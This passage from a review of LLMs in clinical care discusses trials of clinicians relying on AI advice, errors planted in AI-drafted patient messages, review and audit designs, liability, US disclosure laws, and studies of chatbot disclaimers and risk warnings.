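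Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high in the LLM group. An earlier study in the same network of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with a similar tool. It attributed these results partly to fitting the tool into clinicians' work and encouraging its use. In the larger trial, however, the better-rated decisions did not clearly lead to fewer treatment failures.

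### Why the results differ

According to *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), systematic reviews from 2026 find that clinicians using an LLM do better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the effect varies by model, study design and type of case, and many of the studies have a substantial risk of bias. The five trials above differ in at least three ways that could explain their results.

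| Trial | Task | Wrong advice | When clinicians saw the advice | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Six written cases | Planted in three of six cases | When they chose to | 14 points worse than with error-free advice |
| Goh and colleagues | Up to six written cases | None planted | When they asked for it | No significant gain |
| Everett and colleagues | The same written cases | None planted | Before or after answering | 7 to 10 points better |
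| Cusacovich and colleagues | Simulated consultations | The model's own errors | Throughout | 12 points better |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Real primary care | The model's own errors | While writing the record | Better records, no significant change in treatment failures |

The error rate probably matters most. Suppose correct advice raises doctors' accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. If 5% of the advice is wrong, doctors gain 8 points on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30). If half of it is wrong, as in the planted-error group, they lose 10. They break even when 25% of it is wrong. Doctors can therefore be badly misled by wrong advice and still do better overall with an LLM if it is wrong rarely enough.

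The task affects what a doctor can check. A written case contains all the relevant facts, and its author knows the answer. In a clinic, the doctor has to find the facts, and most patients get better or worse for reasons that have little to do with any one decision, so a real benefit is harder to detect.

The workflow affects whether clinicians use the advice. In the Kenyan trial, experts examined 1,000 cases in which the LLM had raised a red alert. They rated 91.8% of its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

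The experts judged the clinical officers' decision about the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. The officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, so in at least 521 of the unjustified cases they followed it only partly or not at all. The main problem with these alerts was therefore that clinicians rejected good advice, and telling hospital staff to be more sceptical would make it worse.

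Doctors in another trial with real patients also showed no sign of copying from the model. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical classifier could not distinguish notes by doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from notes by other doctors. The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the model's assessments. That seems too strong, because the notes would also look alike if the model usually suggested what the doctors would have written anyway.

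### Errors planted in messages to patients

A draft reply is harder to review than a suggested diagnosis in one respect, because the doctor may never form their own opinion. In a study by Biro and colleagues, summarised in epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-generated replies to 18 patient messages. The researchers had planted a factual error or a potentially harmful omission in four of the replies.

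Depending on the error, 7 to 9 of the 20 physicians sent the faulty draft unedited, and 13 to 15 failed to correct the problem adequately. For each error, then, at least four physicians edited the message without adequately correcting the error. 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

The PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that only five to seven of 20 physicians (25% to 35%) fixed each error. These figures are rough because the study included just four errors and drew its 20 physicians from one hospital system. But nearly a quarter of the drafts contained errors, so the physicians had more reason to stay alert than they would with a better tool.

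Suppose an LLM writes 1,000 drafts and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors, slightly more than these physicians did, corrects 20 and lets 30 through. The share of wrong messages falls from 5% to 3%. If each draft takes one minute to read, the reviewer spends nearly 17 hours, or 50 minutes for each error corrected. The reviewer would have to catch 90% of the errors to let no more than five through.

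People reliably catch some kinds of error. In *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this description, but the least experienced did not.

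Reviewers in these situations probably had an advantage, because a doctor knows whether they applied a splint, and a misheard word often makes the sentence odd. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. The audit of the discharge drafts found six omissions, but physicians writing without AI left out the same items 58% of the time, so those items may not have been very important.

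Correcting drafts also takes time, which may cancel out their benefit. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real clinics, doctors seldom used the drafts, nearly always had to edit the ones they used, and did not consistently save time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed the clinical context and could add to the editing work. A doctor under pressure to save time with the tool has a reason not to check its drafts closely.

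### Answering before seeing the advice

A doctor who records an opinion before seeing the model's can compare them. The hospital can also use that first opinion to calculate the two reliance rates (RAIR and RSR).

So far, having doctors answer before they see the AI's analysis has not made them more accurate. Everett and colleagues compared this order with the reverse and found no significant difference in overall scores. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, which was also not significant. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and was significant.

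However, the trial had no planted errors. Doctors who readily accept advice will score well when it is mostly right, so the trial could not show whether a first answer protects against wrong advice. A hospital might reasonably require a first answer only where a wrong diagnosis is dangerous and hard to reverse.

The model must not see the doctor's answer before it produces its own. Everett and colleagues told the model to ignore what the doctor had written, but it didn't always do so. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. A doctor could mistake this overlap for independent confirmation. Software can prevent this by running the model on the patient's record alone and showing the result only after the doctor has answered.

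The Kenyan tool is a less time-consuming version, because the clinical officer writes the diagnosis and plan and the LLM comments on them. The median consultation took 11 minutes with or without the tool. This arrangement doesn't work for LLM-drafted replies, since a doctor who has already written a reply doesn't need a draft.

### Forcing the reviewer to check

Software can prevent clinicians from sending a draft or accepting a diagnosis until they have completed a check. A box labelled "I have reviewed this" is the weakest check, because a clinician can tick it in a second without reading anything. A better check would require the clinician to enter something found only in the record, such as the current dose of the drug in the message.

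There is little direct evidence that requiring clinicians to check an AI's output helps them catch its errors. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered first had to keep or revise their answers after seeing where they and the AI disagreed, and they improved. But nobody compared this requirement with simply showing the same information. In the CORA study, dermatology physicians had to judge every cited passage before giving a final answer, and they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the assistant was wrong. A required check may make clinicians look at the evidence without making them judge it well.

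Reviewing drafts can take a lot of time. In one simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, 1,000 drafts would take 75 hours. Forced checks seem most sensible for a short list of items where errors are dangerous, such as drug doses, allergies and advice not to seek care.

### Reviewing only flagged cases

If software can identify the doubtful outputs, clinicians can spend more time on each of them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning of this kind. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted errors in the advice for three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating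 and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of ratings by three LLMs from different families.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that a simple change to the screen can reduce the harm from an LLM's wrong advice. The traffic-light signal also takes almost no time to read. But the physicians received both kinds of information together, so it is unclear which one helped. The planted errors may also have been easier for other models to spot than errors that all the models share.

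The physicians could still read every recommendation. Sending unflagged outputs unread is riskier. The best evidence for reducing human review comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial compared standard reading by two radiologists with a system in which AI helped decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Among 105,934 women, the AI-supported system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez reports that cancers appearing between screening rounds were no more common with AI support.

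Every mammogram still had at least one human reader, and the AI was an image system built for one task. A hospital can't assume the same approach will work for an LLM that answers all kinds of messages. It would first have to measure how many errors go unflagged.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one missed. If each reviewer independently catches 40% of errors, the second finds 12 of the 30 that remain and 18 get through. Finding those 12 takes another 17 hours, or about 83 minutes each. If both reviewers tend to overlook the same things, such as omissions, the second might find only three.

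The second reader should see the original draft without the first reader's changes or any sign of whether they approved it, and ideally have different knowledge. A pharmacist may notice a wrong dose that two doctors would miss. An LLM from another developer could also act as the second reader at little cost, but someone would need to check its output for mistakes.

The next table compares these designs for 1,000 drafts with 50 errors. In this example, a quick reading of a draft takes one minute and catches 40% of errors, while a careful check against the record takes 4.5 minutes and catches 80%. Software flags 200 drafts, which contain 35 of the 50 errors. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, and a hospital should replace them with its own.

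| Design | Clinicians' time | Errors caught | Errors sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick reading of every draft | 17 hours | 20 | 30 |
| Two independent quick readings | 33 hours | 32 | 18 |
| Careful check of every draft | 75 hours | 40 | 10 |
| Careful check of flagged drafts only | 15 hours | 28 | 22 |
| Careful check of flagged drafts, quick reading of the rest | 28 hours | 34 | 16 |

On these assumptions, combining careful checks with quick readings takes less time than having two people read everything, and catches slightly more errors. The advantage would disappear if clinicians stopped paying attention to unflagged drafts. It also depends heavily on how many errors are flagged. If only 20 of the 50 were flagged, clinicians would miss 22.

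### Auditing after deployment

Reviewers may become less careful after months of good drafts, and they may also lose skill, so a hospital needs to keep measuring how well review works. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. This was only a single before-and-after comparison.

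An audit starts with a random sample of outputs, including those that clinicians approved without changes. The hospital should save the original draft, the final version, and the name and version of the model. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI system to draft 7,545 notes over two months and rated 356 of them. They looked for accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if uncorrected. Severity scores are useful because a simple count of errors would give a misspelled name the same weight as a wrong dose.

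The auditor should be someone other than the clinician who approved the draft, because that clinician may overlook the same error twice. Counting edits is a poor substitute for an audit. As *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes, a low number of edits may mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them properly. Auditors make mistakes too, so a third person should settle disagreements. In one study cited in that paper, the human was wrong in nearly half of the cases where AI and human reviewers disagreed about hospital quality data.

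Suppose an auditor checks 300 outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of outputs checked is a quick way to get this limit. If the hospital produces 10,000 outputs a month, an error rate of 1% would still mean 100 errors a month.

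Even this limit depends on several conditions:

- **The sample was random.** If staff chose the 300 outputs, or checked only quiet weekday mornings, the result may not apply to the rest.
- **The auditor catches every error.** If the auditor notices only 40% of errors, the upper limit rises to about 2.5%.
- **The hospital wants an overall figure.** If 30 of the 300 outputs were in Spanish, the error rate for Spanish could still be almost 10%.
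- **Nothing has changed since.** A new model, new instructions or a new group of patients can make the result obsolete.

An audit of the final messages also can't show whether their accuracy comes from the model or the reviewers. To estimate the reviewers' catch rate, the auditor has to find errors in the original drafts and count how many the reviewers corrected. If the auditor finds 50 faulty drafts and reviewers fixed 20 of them, the estimate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 54%. When errors are rare, finding 50 faulty drafts takes a lot of reading. Planting errors in drafts is quicker, provided the software stops those drafts from reaching patients.

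When the model changes, the hospital should test the tool again before the new version affects patients. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as specific to one version of GPT-4o. The hospital can keep a fixed set of several hundred past cases, including every case in which it found a serious error, and run both the old and new versions on them. Staff should read the cases where the answers differ, because a version with fewer errors overall may make new and more dangerous ones. They should also add new cases periodically, because the vendor may otherwise tune the tool to the old ones.

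The hospital then needs to measure the reviewers again. Suppose a new version cuts errors from 50 to 25 per 1,000 drafts. If reviewers relax and their catch rate falls from 40% to 20%, 20 errors will still get through, compared with 30 before. Missed errors would fall by only a third, although the model makes half as many.

### Who answers for a missed error

The clinician is usually responsible for errors made when using an LLM. *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care* states that clinicians remain legally and ethically accountable for patient care, even when an LLM has shaped what they know about the patient. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians kept full responsibility for their decisions, and the national regulator of medical devices had decided that the tool was outside its remit. The clinician is the one named on the record, though an injured patient may also have a claim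 against the hospital or the developer, depending on the country.

There are good reasons to hold clinicians responsible for the drafts they review. Patients need an identifiable person who can explain a decision and correct it, and a clinician who bears no responsibility for a draft has less reason to read it. Clinicians also know things about the patient that the developer can't.

Review can shift blame to clinicians without giving them any more control. Suppose a hospital gives a doctor one hour to approve 60 drafts. At 4.5 minutes each, checking them properly against the record would take four and a half hours. The doctor can't refuse the work, see how the model produced the drafts or find out that the vendor changed the model last week. If a wrong dose gets through, the hospital and the vendor can both point out that a doctor approved it.

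*Ethical Governance* argues that responsibility can't plausibly rest on individual vigilance when clinicians are short of time. It calls on institutions to record what the LLM wrote and what the clinician changed, provide a way to report doubtful outputs, and assign named teams or committees to deal with them. The paper offers no evidence that these measures reduce errors, but they would at least show afterwards what the clinician had been able to see.

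A fairer division would hold each party responsible for what it controls. The clinician would answer for errors that a competent colleague would have caught with the same information and time. The hospital would answer for setting the workload, choosing the review design and acting on its audits. The developer would answer for faults in the product and changes it didn't disclose. Courts may not divide liability this way, so the hospital should write as much of this division as possible into its contracts and staff policies.

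Measuring the catch rate also affects who can reasonably be blamed for missed errors. A hospital that knows its reviewers catch 40% of errors knows that the other 60% will reach patients. If it keeps using the tool, it has accepted those errors in advance and can't fairly treat each one as a lapse by the doctor who reviewed it.

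## Telling patients and the public about AI use and its limits

A hospital that expects its reviewers to miss some errors has to decide what to tell the patients who receive the results. Many of them won't know AI was involved, as in the discharge scenario described earlier.

Hospital patients first need to know that AI was used in their care. People who consult a chatbot at home already know they are using AI, but they may not know when its answers are unsafe, so they need a warning they can act on. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a tracking poll in which 32% of US adults had used general-purpose LLM tools for health information or advice in the past year.

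### Arguments for and against telling patients

Patients can give proper consent only if they have the facts that could reasonably change their decision. A patient whose treatment plan came from an LLM may want to get a second opinion or ask whether the doctor would have chosen the same plan without it. Some patients may also have good reasons to refuse the use of an LLM in their care.

Another argument for disclosure is honesty. A message signed by a doctor implies that the doctor wrote it, and a chatbot with a nurse's name implies that a nurse is answering. The Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025) defended a California bill by arguing that people should be able to tell a member of their care team from an automated chatbot.

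Telling patients about AI use may also help catch errors. Patients know which tablets they have stopped taking and which symptoms they described. If they know software wrote the summary, they have a reason to read it closely, and they may notice something the reviewer missed.

These arguments don't justify a notice for every use. Patients have nothing to decide about software that schedules appointments or cleans up an image. If every letter carries the same notice, people will probably stop reading it, even when it matters. A hospital that treats a notice as a substitute for its own checks can also push the work of checking onto sick people.

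Labelling advice as AI-generated may also lead patients to distrust good advice. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people judged identically worded medical advice more critically when it was attributed to AI than when it was attributed to a human expert. This isn't necessarily irrational, because people who can't judge advice for themselves have to consider its source. But a patient who ignores a correct instruction because of a label is worse off.

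A hospital can measure this effect on its own patients. Where the law doesn't already require a notice, it could add one to a random half of its reviewed messages and ask patients whether they were satisfied. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in satisfaction from 80% to 75%, it would need about 1,100 replies in each group. It should also count how many patients followed the advice and how many reported a mistake. A small loss of satisfaction might be worth accepting if patients caught more errors in their medication lists.

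A patient who reads a notice that the hospital uses AI has consented to it only if they can say no and still get care. If a patient refuses software that drafts visit notes, the doctor can switch it off and type the notes instead. Excluding one patient from a sepsis alarm that monitors a whole ward would be harder, and that patient might be less safe. The hospital therefore needs to decide which uses patients can refuse before it writes the notice.

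A reasonable compromise is to tell patients when AI has influenced a diagnosis or treatment, when it has written something about their health, and when they might mistake it for a person. "An AI program drafted this letter from your records, and Dr Shah checked the list of medicines" is more informative than "We use AI to improve your care." The hospital should name a reviewer only if that person had time to check.

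### What California and Texas require

Several US states now require some disclosure. California and Texas each have two relevant laws, and all four are in force.

| Law | In force since | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | 1 January 2025 | Health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices must label AI-generated messages about a patient's health |
| Texas SB 1188 | 1 September 2025 | Practitioners must disclose their use of AI for diagnostic purposes and review the records it creates |
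| California AB 489 | 1 January 2026 | Nobody may present AI as a licensed health professional |
| Texas HB 149 | 1 January 2026 | Providers must tell patients about AI used in their care |

Under AB 3030, reproduced in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), the label must appear prominently at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat or video, and be spoken at the start and end of an audio message. A labeled message must also explain how to reach a human. Messages about appointments, billing and other administrative matters need no label.

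AB 3030 also exempts any message that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. This limits the number of notices and draws attention to the messages that no clinician has checked. The National Law Review describes the law's aims as transparency, informed decision-making and accountability, but under the exemption many patients will never learn that AI wrote to them. The exemption also depends on providers catching errors when they review messages. In the study of planted errors in draft replies, most of the physicians failed to correct each error adequately, yet none of those replies would have needed a label if they had been real messages in California.

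AB 489 makes it unlawful to provide health advice through AI while letting people believe that it comes from a licensed professional, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*. The ban covers protected job titles and any other wording that could give this impression. The Board can respond to violations with cease-and-desist letters, citations or formal discipline. The law doesn't stop a chatbot from giving medical advice as long as its maker doesn't present it as a licensed professional.

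The Board also tells psychologists to identify AI-generated content clearly, including treatment summaries and reports that AI only partly wrote. This goes further than AB 3030, which doesn't require a psychologist at a clinic to label an AI-drafted letter they have carefully reviewed. Leaving the label off would still be unwise given the Board's advice.

Texas's SB 1188 covers AI that recommends a diagnosis or a course of treatment from a patient's record. Pierce explains in *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access* that physicians must both tell the patient about the AI and review what it has written. The law firm Phelps Dunbar notes that physicians can tell the patient verbally or in writing, but have to decide who will do so and where to record the disclosure.

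HB 149 is broader. The Texas Legislature's published text requires providers to disclose AI use to the patient or the patient's representative by the day the service or treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* warns that the law could affect virtually any AI system used in connection with care. Providers can disclose through a link to a separate web page, which is convenient for the hospital but easy for patients to ignore. A general notice on the first day may also leave patients unsure which later decisions involved AI.

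Other states have focused on particular uses of AI. The American Medical Association lists a Utah law on AI in clinical care and laws in Illinois, Nevada and Utah on AI in mental health services.

Knowing that a chatbot is a machine may not protect people from its mistakes. The California Legislature's analysis of AB 489 quotes the psychologist Celeste Kidd, who argues that chatbots give an illusion of reliability that is very hard to break, even when users know they are talking to AI. Anyone who opens ChatGPT already knows it is AI but still needs help deciding whether to act on its answer.

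### How often chatbots give disclaimers

One simple way to inform patients is to put a disclaimer in the answer itself. The published share of answers with disclaimers ranges from about 1% to 97%, largely because researchers count different things.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models said they were not medical professionals or not qualified to give medical advice. "Please see your doctor" didn't count as a disclaimer. In early 2025, they put 500 common medical questions to models from 2022 to 2025, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer was 26.3% for the 2022 model, 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 gave none.

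The decline is probably real, but less smooth than these averages make it look. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rates also differed greatly between developers in the same year. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, compared with 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Answers about medicines and their interactions were the least likely to include a disclaimer. Across all models, only 2.5% had one, compared with 14.1% for symptoms and treatment and 12.6% for mental health. This is worrying because people can easily act on a wrong answer about a drug at home.

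Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 medical images and report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match their own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images that year, depending on the image type. Averaging the four 2025 models equally gives about 10%.

Reis and colleagues counted referrals to a doctor as well as disclaimers. They gave 227 real patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and got 908 answers. Two people had rated 77 of the questions as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. The researchers compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of two doctors, then used GPT-4o to classify each answer on a five-step scale from no disclaimer to urgent referral.

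Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, either outright or if symptoms got worse. All four models tended to give stronger referrals for more urgent questions. Only four of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions did not clearly recommend seeing a professional.

The advice was less useful for judging how soon to seek care. GPT-4o gave an urgent referral in only 23 of 227 answers, and two of those were for low-urgency questions. So at least 19 of the 40 high-urgency questions got no urgent referral, although some of those patients may have needed a prompt appointment rather than an ambulance. Most low-urgency questions, where self-care was a reasonable start, still got explicit advice to see a doctor. If a chatbot gives that advice to nearly everyone, people who need to see a doctor may not take it seriously.

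Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, tested ten models on low back pain in November 2025. They also counted advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer. The models included a disclaimer in 207 of 250 answers to text questions (82.8%) but in only 14 of 50 answers about scans (28%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 included one in all 25 of its text answers and in none of its five answers about scans.

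The image figure is a rough estimate based on five deliberately difficult cases. Three of them required the models to write a radiology report, which normally wouldn't include a warning to see a doctor. Gemini 3 Pro was also an exception, with a higher rate on images (60%) than on text (36%). Still, the models were much worse at reading the scans than at answering the text questions, so users often got no warning when they most needed one.

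| Study | What counted as a disclaimer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | A statement that the model is not a professional or not qualified to advise | 26.3% for the 2022 model, 0.97% for 2025 models |
| Reis and colleagues | Advice to see a professional | 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues | A disclaimer or advice to consult a doctor | 82.8% for text, 28% for images |

These results suggest that chatbots have largely stopped mentioning their limits but still advise people to see a doctor. All three studies tested models that developers have since replaced, so current rates may differ.

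### Whether disclaimers change what people do

A disclaimer would be most useful if it appeared more often with dangerous answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) used ten fictional cases and found almost no correlation for DeepSeek R1 between how often its answers to a case carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. A user would therefore have learned very little about an answer's safety from whether it carried a disclaimer.

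Some evidence suggests that a clear instruction to talk to a physician works. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, gave people medical problems known to draw harmful advice from assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Randomly selected replies told them not to act without first talking to a physician. According to Reis and colleagues, people who heard this were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. Reis and colleagues also cite research in which disclaimers alone had little effect on users.

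In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot exchanges about five health problems. Depending on the exchange, between 50% and 89% said they would seek a second opinion after advice with a disclaimer, but as many as 88% said the same after some advice without one. The content of the advice seems to have mattered more than the disclaimer. One reply told a user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. Nearly 89% wanted a second opinion, but 76.5% had already judged the advice inaccurate.

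People were worse at spotting some other mistakes. More than a third accepted a reply that blamed a headache with visual disturbance on eye strain or dehydration. The researchers themselves decided which advice was accurate. They also didn't vary the disclaimers independently of the content, so the study can't show what a disclaimer would have added to any particular reply.

### An experiment on explaining the risks

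Zhou and colleagues tested whether a fuller explanation works better than the usual "AI can make mistakes." They randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. The comparison group saw only that sentence, at the bottom of a chat window. The other four groups first read a series of cards about the risks of LLMs:

- General risks only
- Health-specific risks only
- General risks, with an explanation of how LLMs work
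- Health-specific risks, with an explanation of how LLMs work

Each risk card described a risk, gave an example from a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the reply. Participants had to wait five seconds before moving on, and they had to rate each card's importance. The explanations of how LLMs work included how the model generates likely text and why it is hard to trace a claim to a source, among other points.

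Everyone then read the same five conversations, about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Afterwards they used scales from 1 to 5 to rate their trust in AI for health information, across 11 statements, and their confidence in deciding when to use it.

Average trust was 2.73 among the 384 people who had read cards and 3.13 among the 116 who hadn't, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (95% interval 0.24 to 0.66), which is usually considered small to medium. Health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones did. Adding an explanation of how LLMs work may have lowered it slightly more, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071).

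The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on an LLM. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that was also not significant. The comments help explain why. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but few wrote what they would check or how. Some drew the wrong lesson. One concluded from an example about privacy that an AI could obtain a real person's medical records.

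The effect also depended on what people wanted from the model. After reading the cards, they shifted from LLMs towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for help in living with an impairment, but they still preferred an LLM for company when lonely. A warning about false information may matter little to people who use a chatbot because they are lonely.

#### Differences by knowledge of AI

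Participants had first answered two questions testing their knowledge of LLMs, scored from 0 to 2. In the comparison group, people with the lowest scores trusted LLMs most and felt surest about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most among people with low scores, bringing their trust closer to that of people with high scores. Only people with high scores became more confident about when to rely on a model. People who don't enjoy analytical thinking became less confident.

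Zhou and colleagues treat these differences as exploratory. They report ten tests of this kind, and only the link between AI knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple testing. They also measured AI knowledge with only two questions, which is a crude measure.

The paper regards it as a shortcoming that the cards didn't make readers more confident, but people who know little about LLMs and feel sure about when to use them arguably ought to become less confident. Confidence is useful only if it goes with better decisions, and the experiment didn't measure those. It can't show whether readers of the cards would have rejected more bad advice or just ignored more good advice. Participants also rated their trust soon after reading about the risks, so the effect may fade.

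### Showing people where a model fails

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, came closer to measuring calibrated trust. They showed 418 people in the UK 15 results from an image classifier for skin lesions (not an LLM). For each result, participants rated their trust and estimated its accuracy. The researchers compared the ratings with the classifier's actual performance on the cases each participant saw.

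Before starting, participants received one of five introductions. The most detailed one showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the result. Compared with the least informative one, it had a small and inconsistent effect on how well people's ratings matched the software's performance. There was no evidence that people improved over the 15 cases.

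Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in individual results and the software's performance, and the introduction accounted for only about another 3%. But some of the difference between these percentages comes from how the gap was measured. Because the software did better on some sets than on others, even people who gave every result the same rating would have been closer to its performance on some sets. For the trust ratings themselves, the cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introduction for 5.4%. The safer conclusion is that one advance demonstration of a model's weaknesses doesn't teach people which results to doubt.

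### What people do with a chatbot's advice

Most research on chatbots for patients has not involved patients. Pal, Wangmo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI/LLMs for Plain Language Medical Information*, reviewed 44 studies published up to July 2024 and found only three that did. This matters because a model that can answer correctly may still not help the person using it.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, showed this in a study of 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, named the conditions that might be responsible, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

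| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same LLMs | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without an LLM had odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high as those of LLM users, and did about as well at choosing what to do. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

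Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with about 95% when the model had the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the user never added any. The models also sometimes misinterpreted what users told them. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

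Relevant conditions were also lost at the end, when at most about half of the people whose conversation mentioned one included one in their answer. This was partly because users had little to help them pick out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and users' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%.

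A warning that lowers trust doesn't address most of these problems. It doesn't get users to mention the symptom they left out, and it may lead them to dismiss the one correct suggestion. A better warning for these users would prompt them for the missing facts and list the signs that they should get help at once.

All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. But a hospital or developer would have to test that with real people, because exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did with the models, and conversations with simulated patients also predicted this poorly.

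### A generic and a specific warning about the same drug

Suppose someone with back pain asks a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen?" They take warfarin, a blood thinner, but don't think to mention it. The chatbot replies that most adults can take ibuprofen for a few days. The reply could come with either of these warnings:

- **Generic:** "AI can make mistakes. Check important information."
- **Specific:** "Ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding if you take a blood thinner such as warfarin. Do you take any other medicines? If you do, or aren't sure, ask a pharmacist before you take it."

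The generic warning would probably change little, because it appears under every answer. The reply is also true of most adults, so someone who checks it on a website may well find it confirmed. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the people who saw only this kind of warning and knew least about LLMs were the most trusting. Every group in the experiment saw a warning, so it can't rule out a small benefit.

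The specific warning should do better because it prompts the user to supply the fact they left out. Such omissions were common in the conversations Bean and colleagues studied. The warning is also about health, and health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones. It also gives the user something to do. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they included instructions on how to respond. In Bickmore and colleagues' experiment, the instruction to talk to a physician had a similar purpose.

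Specific warnings can also mislead. Someone with kidney disease might read a warning about taking ibuprofen with blood thinners and conclude that ibuprofen is safe for them, though they should be careful with it too. If the chatbot writes the warning, it may leave out the most important risk or invent one. Developers could reduce these errors by having pharmacists write fixed warnings for common drugs, but long lists would soon become as easy to ignore as the generic sentence.

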